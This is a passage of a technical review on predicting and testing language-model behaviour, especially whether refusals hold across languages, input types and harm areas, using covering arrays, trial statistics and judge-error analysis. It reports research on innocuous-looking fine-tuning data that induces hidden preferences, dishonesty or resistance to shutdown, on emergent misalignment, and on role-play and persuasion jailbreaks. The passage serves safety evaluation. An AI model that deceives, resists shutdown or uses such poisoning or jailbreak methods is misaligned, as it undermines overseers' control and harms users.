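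A related problem affects the study's finding that the languages in which models do best are the worst sources of examples (a correlation of −0.93). Philippy and colleagues scored each source language by its average over all the other languages, so the average for English leaves out English, the easiest target, while the average for Bengali includes it. This difference alone would produce a strong negative correlation.

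Philippy and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, which compares how two sets of sentences are arranged relative to one another. In the experiments with African languages, CKA barely predicted transfer, with an average correlation of 0.10. Developers therefore cannot rely on any single measure of internal similarity for all models and tasks.

### Making representations more similar

If similar representations caused good transfer, making them more similar should improve transfer. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained copies of XLM-R, a model with 270 million weights, to represent translations more similarly, using language pairs such as German–English and Korean–Kazakh. They then fine-tuned the copies on English examples of two tasks, labelling parts of speech and sorting sentences by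 topic, and tested them in nine other languages.

When researchers fine-tuned the whole model, making the languages more similar changed average accuracy by at most four percentage points in either direction. When they kept the model fixed and trained only a final layer for the task, making whole sentences more similar across languages raised accuracy at sorting sentences by 10 to 15 points, while making only individual words more similar lowered it by 6 to 20 points. Measures of how much closer the languages had moved did not reliably predict which copies of the model would improve.

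Veitsman and colleagues traced this to the weight changes involved in each kind of training. The changes that would make representations more similar were often almost at right angles to those that would improve the task. In those cases, a small step towards one goal has almost no effect on the other, according to the formula that Miao and colleagues used for refusal training.

The experiment is a limited test of the general idea because many languages were already represented very similarly, with a score of about 0.98 for Spanish and English, which left little room for improvement. Still, it shows that a developer can't assume a higher similarity score means better transfer. Similarity may predict transfer partly because both depend on something else, such as the amount of pretraining text.

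### Side effects of fine-tuning data

Behaviour is harder to forecast than ability, because fine-tuning can change it in ways the data does not suggest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that this was discovered only after release. To study such cases at scale, they used software to search for small datasets that look ordinary but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They found 6,575, covering eight behaviours.

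Machine-learning researchers were then shown 64 of the datasets and predicted a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Having only people read the data is therefore a poor safeguard, and adding a strong model improves it.

These results probably understate how well people would predict the effects of ordinary data, since the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict. Some of the effects may also be small, because a dataset qualified if it raised the behaviour clearly above its usual rate and at least three test answers showed it.

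Developers can look at how a model represents training data instead of reading the data themselves. One proposal uses persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, like those Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced through pretraining. Before using the training examples, developers would measure how far they lie along the direction for an unwanted trait, such as evil. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues as an example of screening training data with such methods.

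Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a method that doesn't require choosing a trait first. They ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its internal activity, h. They then added this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions:

new activity = activity + α × h

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjusted model is meant to behave as if it had trained on the data. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

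They tested the method on datasets designed to give a model a hidden preference for a particular animal, place or leader without mentioning it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one when asked for its favourite.

| Object | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
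| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four objects. It badly underestimated the effect for Reagan, and for New York City it predicted a rise when the rate collapsed. It still did better than screening by keywords or by a language model, neither of which detected anything in any of the datasets. But Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result as the prediction. A developer who did not yet know the outcome could not choose α this way, so real forecasts would probably be worse.

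The method was also unreliable at ranking datasets by risk. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on four datasets that contained no openly harmful requests and measured how often it then gave unsafe answers. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 40.75%.

| Dataset | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions without safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Instructions with safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
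| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted that all four datasets would make the model less safe. But it rated both sets of instructions as riskier than both sets of code, when the reverse was true, so a developer using it to choose the safest dataset would have chosen the insecure code.

A more limited forecast is which questions a model will answer harmfully once it has become misaligned. In their study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activity on each test question before the harmful fine-tuning. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict from this activity how harmful the answers would be afterwards. The statistical model explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness across questions it had not been trained on.

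The statistical model learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it could make predictions only after someone had carried out the harmful fine-tuning and measured the results. In practice, someone could test a fine-tuned model on some questions and use the statistical model to estimate which others need checking. The evidence is also limited to three combinations of model, training data and questions, all with Qwen models of 32 billion weights.

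Zhang and colleagues also found a possible reason why such predictions work. When the model represented a question more like the training prompts, fine-tuning tended to affect the two more similarly. If this holds more widely, a developer could compare the model's representations of test questions and training prompts in advance and check the closest questions first.

### Will refusals hold in a new language?

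To test predictions of refusal in a way comparable to the maths experiment, researchers would leave out one language, predict how often a model refuses harmful requests in it, and compare the prediction with the model's answers. The studies of refusal across languages described earlier measured refusals, internal signals or both, but did not include this test. Their results still show which predictors are likely to fail.

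The amount of web text in a language was the best language feature for predicting maths scores, but it looks less reliable for predicting safety. In the EU-language tests by Kanepajs and colleagues, it was clearly related to harmful answers in only two of the five models. One likely reason is that which languages developers choose for refusal training may depend little on how much web text each language has. Outsiders usually don't know which languages were chosen.

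A model's internal signals of harm do not reliably predict whether it will refuse either. Aziz and colleagues found that models can separate harmful from harmless requests internally and still fail to refuse the harmful ones, so a forecast based on that separation would have missed much of the drop in refusals in low-resource languages.

The strength of the signal might be a better predictor. Aziz and colleagues had to strengthen the signal more in lower-resource languages to get the most refusals from Qwen2.5 7B. But they used this finding to explain and repair failures, not to predict refusal rates in languages they hadn't tested.

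Other measures have worked in one model and failed in another. The separation score for harmful and harmless requests ranked five languages by safety almost correctly in Qwen2.5 14B, but wrongly ranked Yoruba above German in Llama 3.1 8B. Ivanova also found that similar refusal directions and similar behaviour did not always go together, though she tested only one model and three added languages.

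Oppong and colleagues relied most heavily on internal evidence. They used the geometry of the models' activity, rather than the models' answers, to classify whether refusal transferred from English to each language. Their classifications are therefore closer to predictions than to findings about behaviour. To check them, researchers would need to count how often the same models refuse the same requests in each language.

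## How should evaluations cover pairings absent from training?

Developers cannot test a model on every combination of language, input type and request, but they can cover every pair of these conditions by testing a small share of the combinations. They can then add tests where the training data has gaps or forecasts are uncertain. These tests catch many failures that testing one condition at a time would miss, but they cannot show that the untested combinations are safe, because some failures depend on three or more conditions at once.

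### Every pair in 240 cells

Suppose a developer wants to check refusals across 20 languages, 5 input types (such as text, speech and images), 12 areas of harm and 4 styles of request (such as a plain question or a role-play). That makes 20 × 5 × 12 × 4 = 4,800 combinations, or cells.

Software engineers handle this kind of problem with a covering array. An array of strength t is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors occurs at least once. Here the factors are language, input type, area of harm and style. An array of strength 2 must include all 548 pairs of values, such as Hindi with speech, Hindi with fraud, and speech with fraud. Each cell covers six of these pairs.

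*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) gives a lower bound on the size of a covering array of strength t, found by taking the t factors with the most values and multiplying their numbers of values. For strength 2 this is 20 × 12 = 240 cells, because each cell covers only one pairing of language and area of harm.

In this example, 240 cells are also enough. One way to choose them is to number the languages from 0 to 19 and the areas of harm from 0 to 11, and make one cell for each pair. The remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 5 gives the input type, and the remainder when it is divided by 4 gives the style. For instance, language 7 and harm 6 add up to 13, which gives input type 3 and style 1. Every pairing of values from two different factors then occurs in at least one cell. A similar rule covers all combinations of three factors in 1,200 cells.

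| Strength | Cells | Share of all cells | Trials at 300 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.4% | 6,000 |
| 2 | 240 | 5% | 72,000 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 25% | 360,000 |
| 4 | 4,800 | 100% | 1,440,000 |

### How many trials each cell needs

The last column assumes 300 trials per cell because harmful answers may be rare. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is:

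P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 4.9%. A developer who sees none in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With no failures in n trials, the upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

The trials have to be independent, so the developer needs 300 different requests. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests would provide less information, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

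Even with 72,000 trials, a cell that sometimes fails can pass by chance. If all 240 cells had a failure rate of 1%, about 12 would still show no failures. To be 95% confident that no cell with a failure rate of 1% or more passes by chance, the developer would need about 844 trials per cell, or about 203,000 in total.

A smaller plan is to run 25 trials per cell, or 6,000 in total. Each language gets 300 trials, spread over all 12 areas of harm. If there are no failures in Hindi, the average failure rate across the Hindi cells tested is probably below 1%. But 25 trials without a failure show only that the rate in a single cell is probably below about 11%, so a serious weakness in spoken Hindi requests about fraud could go unnoticed.

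Published tests vary widely in how low a failure rate they can establish. The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash in four African languages used 14 requests per language, so even a perfect result would only put the failure rate below 19%. Krasnodębska and colleagues used 1,400 requests per language, 100 for each category of crime. After balanced refusal training, their 70B model gave no harmful answers in English, Spanish or Portuguese. That puts the failure rate below about 0.2% for each of these three languages, but only below about 3% for each category within a language. Both limits assume that the automatic judges missed no harmful answers.

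### Which combinations did training lack?

A covering array treats all pairs alike, whether or not training included them. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a measure of the gap between training and use, called set-difference coverage:

set-difference coverage = (combinations in use that training lacked) / (all combinations in use)

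It is 0 if training included every combination in use and 1 if training included none of them, so a high value means poor coverage, despite the name.

Suppose refusal training contains four kinds of request: typed English about weapons, typed English about fraud, typed Hindi about fraud, and spoken English about fraud. Users send three kinds: typed English about weapons, typed Hindi about weapons, and spoken Hindi about fraud.

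| Size of combination | In use | Missing from training | Set-difference coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Triples | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The missing pairs are Hindi with speech and Hindi with weapons. A developer who checked languages, input types and areas of harm only separately would find no gap. The measure counts each combination once, regardless of how many people use it, so a developer would also want to know how often people use the missing ones.

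Cody and colleagues tested whether combinations missing from training predict errors. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 9,000 upright images, then gave it rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map that places similar images together. They counted an image as uncovered if any two of its factor values never appeared together in the upright images.

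| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so the method can pick out difficult test cases. But the network also got 79% of the covered images wrong at 90°. None of the four factors recorded the rotation itself, so an image could count as covered even though the network had never seen a digit at that angle.

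The measure was much worse at predicting overall accuracy. The share of combinations in the rotated images that were absent from training was 0.07 at both 15° and 75°, although accuracy was 95% at 15° and 20% at 75°. The reverse measure, the share of training combinations absent from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell, but this relationship disappeared when the researchers left out the map region. The choice of factors therefore matters, and a developer who records languages but not dialects or scripts could miss the gap that causes the failures.

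Cody and colleagues present their results as a reply to critics who argued that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. The reply is only partial, because those critics meant coverage of activity inside a network, measured against every possible combination. Set-difference coverage instead compares two real datasets, so it doesn't count combinations that never occur.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, extended the evidence to six small datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They compared the training data with the test cases a classifier got right and with those it got wrong, and found a difference in coverage in almost every case. Much of this difference may be due to the unequal sizes of the two groups. If a classifier is right on 90 cases and wrong on 10, the 10 wrong cases will contain fewer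 of the training combinations even if the errors are random. The difference also grew with accuracy, as it would if group size were the cause. The evidence that set-difference coverage predicts errors is therefore weaker than the number of datasets suggests.

### Do failures involve only a few factors?

Testing pairs makes sense if most failures depend on only one or two factors. The evidence for this comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, describes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors caused most failures, and nearly all failures involved at most six. For example, a two-factor fault might occur only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2.

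Even in ordinary software, testing every small combination of inputs can miss many faults. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports tests on train control software with deliberately inserted faults. Test arrays covering every pair of input values (strength 2) found 52% of the faults on average, and arrays covering every combination of four (strength 4) found only 60%.

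An AI model has no line of code that names the factors behind a fault, and its errors can depend on odd combinations of them. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes a vision network whose errors in a driving simulator fit no simple rule such as "it misses white cars". When a white car of one model was next to a pedestrian in white trousers, the network detected the pedestrian but missed the car. With a different model of white car, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

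*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct test of the few-factors rule on recent models. It gave four small open models 1,500 questions about images, with the image degraded (by blur, for example), the question altered (by typing errors, for example), or both. It used five kinds of change to each, at four strengths, making 40 single changes and 400 joint ones. It ran every combination for every question, so the results can be used to check what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

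Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but it answered 28.7% of them incorrectly under at least one combination of changes. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8%. Fewer than 0.6% of the tests with combined changes failed, so an average over all tests would have looked excellent. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance variation explains few of the failures.

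They then treated the kind and strength of each change as four factors and built covering arrays of strength 2, each with 25 tests per question. If every failure depended on at most two of these factors, the arrays would have found all the affected questions. The table shows the share of affected questions that different sets of 25 tests found.

| Choice of 25 joint tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
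|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array of strength 2 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

For over 40% of the affected questions, the failures depended on three or four factors. This is partly because each strength level altered the question afresh, so a stronger change could put errors in different words. The number of factors also depends on how a factor is defined. If each altered image and each altered question counts as a single value, every failure involves only two factors, but covering all the pairs then takes all 400 tests.

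Covering arrays still did better than random tests. But the few-factors rule does not hold well enough in these models for a developer to treat finding no failures on any pair as proof of safety.

### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

Developers may be able to predict a model's accuracy on some of the larger combinations instead of testing them. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) does this for models that classify images or text. If changes to the input affect a model independently, its accuracy under several changes is roughly the product of its accuracies under each. For example, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% for all three changes combined.

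This product counts the model's ordinary errors more than once. If a model is right on 82% of unchanged images and two changes have no effect on it, the product is 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67%, although the true accuracy is still 82%. Dividing by the accuracy on unchanged images once for each change after the first corrects this.

Because changes often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest on test results with one or two changes and used it to predict results with three or four, instead of relying on the product. In the main experiment, each of three changes could be absent or at one of five severity levels, giving 216 combinations. They trained the forest on the 91 combinations with at most two changes and used it to predict results for the other 125.

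The paper reports an error below 7% for average accuracy over groups of combinations, with 60–80% fewer runs of the model. The error was larger in the one group that contained only untested combinations, where a forecast matters most. All three changes were severe in that group, and the error reached 10.9 percentage points in one of the five tasks. The results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the forest's settings using real results for three changes, which a developer trying to avoid those tests would not have.

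A random forest can also miss safety failures, because it averages results from its training data and so cannot predict a score below the lowest one there. If the model refuses at least 80% of harmful requests in every test with one or two unusual conditions, a forest trained on those tests will predict at least 80% for every untested combination, even if three conditions together reduce refusals to 20%.

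Nobody has shown that the method works for refusals by chat models. In the example with 4,800 cells, if a developer started from a plain question in typed English about one area of harm, 469 cells would differ from it in at most two factors, about twice as many as the covering array contains. Languages also can't be ordered the way mild and severe blur can, so a developer can't assume that results in Bengali will fall between those in Hindi and Tamil.

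### An order for testing

These methods are most useful in combination, and the order matters.

The developer should begin by listing the conditions that users can combine, because later steps won't help them find gaps in a factor missing from the list. Including an extra factor often adds little work. For example, adding whether the user wants the answer in English or in the language of the request doubles the number of cells to 9,600, but 240 are still enough to cover every pair.

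Next, the developer should list the pairings absent from training, separately for pretraining and for refusal training, which covers less. Suppose refusal training includes typed requests in all 20 languages but speech, images and other input types only in English. Of the 548 pairs, 76 are missing, or 14%, but 3,648 of the 4,800 cells, or 76%, contain one of these pairs. Developers of closed models would have to publish these lists or share them with evaluators.

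The third step is to test a covering set, which includes every pair of conditions at least once and so doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the failures are. Wan and Wang's results show that this is not always the fastest way to find failures. Testing the strongest changes first did better on blurred images and misspelled questions, but no language or area of harm is the strongest in that sense. A developer with full results from earlier models can first run the cells that failed most often in those models. In Wan and Wang's experiment, ten tests in that order found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% when the strongest changes came first. Collecting the earlier results from scratch would have taken at least 327,000 model runs, so this approach mainly suits developers who test one model after another.

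After the covering set, the developer can forecast the remaining cells and test those with the least certain forecasts. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, offer a way to combine uncertainty with gaps in training:

priority = uncertainty of the forecast × Σ (missing combinations of size t) / t

A cell with two missing pairs and one missing triple gets a weight of 2/2 + 1/3 = 1.33 before the developer multiplies it by the uncertainty. Katragadda and colleagues used this rule to choose training examples, not tests. Across six datasets, it gave the best results in six comparisons, while a standard method did so in seven. That method picks the cases about which several models are most uncertain on average.

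Multiplying the two numbers gives low priority to a cell whose forecast is confident but wrong. This is another reason to test the covering set first, regardless of forecasts. Each added cell also needs several different requests, since one or two templates from a new language made the forecasts worse in the school maths experiment.

The last step is an adaptive search, in which software uses each result to choose the next test. Tuncali and colleagues combined such a search with a covering array. In their scenario, a pedestrian stepped out from beside a parked car, and the array varied the speeds, positions, car model and colours. The simulated vehicle hit something in 67 of the 195 tests. The software then made small changes to the passing tests that had come closest to a collision. With at most 300 more simulations for each requirement, it found 5 more collisions and 8 more cases in which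 the camera system took too long to detect something.

The search needs a score that shows how close a passing test came to failure. For driving, this can be the distance between the car and the pedestrian. For an open chat model, it could be the probability that the answer begins with a refusal, which drops before the model complies. For a closed model, the developer may have only a judge's rating of the answer.

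Search comes last because it needs good starting points and tends to stay near them. Evaluators also have to keep its results separate from the others, because the software is designed to find failures. Those failures show that a weakness exists, but their number doesn't measure how often ordinary requests fail.

### Translated requests and native ones

To test a model in 20 languages, a developer needs requests in all of them. Translating one set into every language makes the results comparable. But translation can change a request's meaning, as it did with some of the Latvian requests in the EU-language tests.

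Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used human translators in *Same Model, Different Weakness* because translation software often alters tone and idiom. Their 363 attacks used role-play, persuasion and similar techniques, which depend on both. Commercial translation services may also filter harmful text, and may filter some kinds of harm more than others. Two native speakers translated the requests into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the translations.

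The researchers tested four models, each with text alone and with text plus an image. Nine native speakers per language rated the answers, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack. The table shows the share of such ratings, averaged over the two input types.

| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 11% |
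| Qwen Omni | 31% | 36% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 32% |

Pixtral Large was the least safe model in English, while Qwen Omni was the least safe in Spanish. Different people rated the two languages, and a difference in strictness could explain an overall rise or fall, but it could not easily explain why one model's rate rose while another's fell by a third. A buyer who compared these models only in English could therefore choose the wrong one for Spanish speakers, even though Spanish has plenty of training text.

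The translators did not adapt the attacks to Mexican culture, which kept the requests comparable across languages but left out those that only a local user would think of. Translated requests test whether a model treats the same request alike in two languages. Native speakers have to write new requests to cover local slang, scams or targets. A developer needs both sets and should report their results separately, because a difference between languages in the native set may come from the requests rather than the language.

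### Judges that vary by language

With 72,000 answers to grade, a developer will rely mostly on automatic judges, and their errors can create or hide differences between languages. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 1% of the model's answers are harmful in both English and Telugu, and the judge catches 80% of them in each language. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in English and 5% in Telugu, the measured rates are 1.8% and 5.8%. The model appears about three times as dangerous in Telugu, although it is equally safe in both languages, because false alarms can outnumber harmful answers when harmful answers are rare.

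When the judge misses harmful answers, the measured failure rate is too low. If it catches only half of the harmful answers in a language, then zero detected failures in 300 trials means the true rate is below about 2% rather than 1%. In the joint test by government institutes, the AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 19% of the answers in Telugu and Japanese, far more than the 1% failure rate the developer is trying to measure.

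Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Krasnodębska and colleagues had two safety classifiers grade each answer and used a third model to settle disagreements. If both classifiers miss the same harmful answer in Latvian, the third model never checks it. The same two classifiers had also selected the test requests, so the test could omit a kind of harm that either of them fails to recognise in Latvian.

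High agreement between judges can be misleading too. On requests written to be harmful, the models that Krasnodębska and colleagues considered as judges gave the same label more than 90% of the time. But if two judges each label 95% of requests as harmful at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which the researchers also computed, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

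The most reliable check is to have native speakers grade a sample of answers in every language, including answers that the judge passed. If they find no harmful answers among 300 random passes, probably fewer than 1% of all passes are harmful. More than one person should grade each answer, because people also disagree. Ford and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 71% of the time in English and 74% in Spanish.

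### How current testing compares

Most published safety tests cannot reveal gaps between languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Paul Röttger and colleagues, in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78%) were only in English. The survey counted datasets, so it does not show how much multilingual testing developers do privately.

Tests that include other languages usually vary few other conditions. Krasnodębska and colleagues covered every combination of 12 languages and 14 categories of crime, but only in typed text. Ford and colleagues tested every combination of language and input type, but with only two of each. The government institutes' joint test covered ten languages and two models. In the example with 20 languages and 5 input types, 100 pairings need testing, and Ford and colleagues' design would cover four of them.

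Grading answers is now a bigger obstacle than running the model. Wan and Wang collected 2.6 million answers from four small models, 36 times as many as the 72,000 trials in the example. Ford and colleagues needed 52,272 human ratings for 5,808 answers, or nine per answer. At that rate, the 72,000 trials would require 648,000 ratings.
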